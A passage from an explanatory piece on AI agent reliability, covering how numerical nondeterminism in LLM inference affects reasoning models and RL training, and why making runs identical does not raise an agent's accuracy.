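More capable models may need this protection more. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changes in batch size or hardware especially affect reasoning models, because a tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Repeatability can also help performance. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, small numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the one that learned from them made training collapse. Training went smoothly once the two matched exactly, although a standard statistical correction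 also worked.

Identical output is still a narrow form of reliability. The agent that solves every task 60 percent of the time would always solve some tasks and always fail others if engineers made its runs on each task identical, including what its tools return. Its outcome consistency would rise to 1, but its expected accuracy would still be 60 percent. The change would help engineers reproduce and study each failure. But an airline's customers phrase refund requests in different ways, and an agent with repeatable calculations can still make a different decision when the wording changes.
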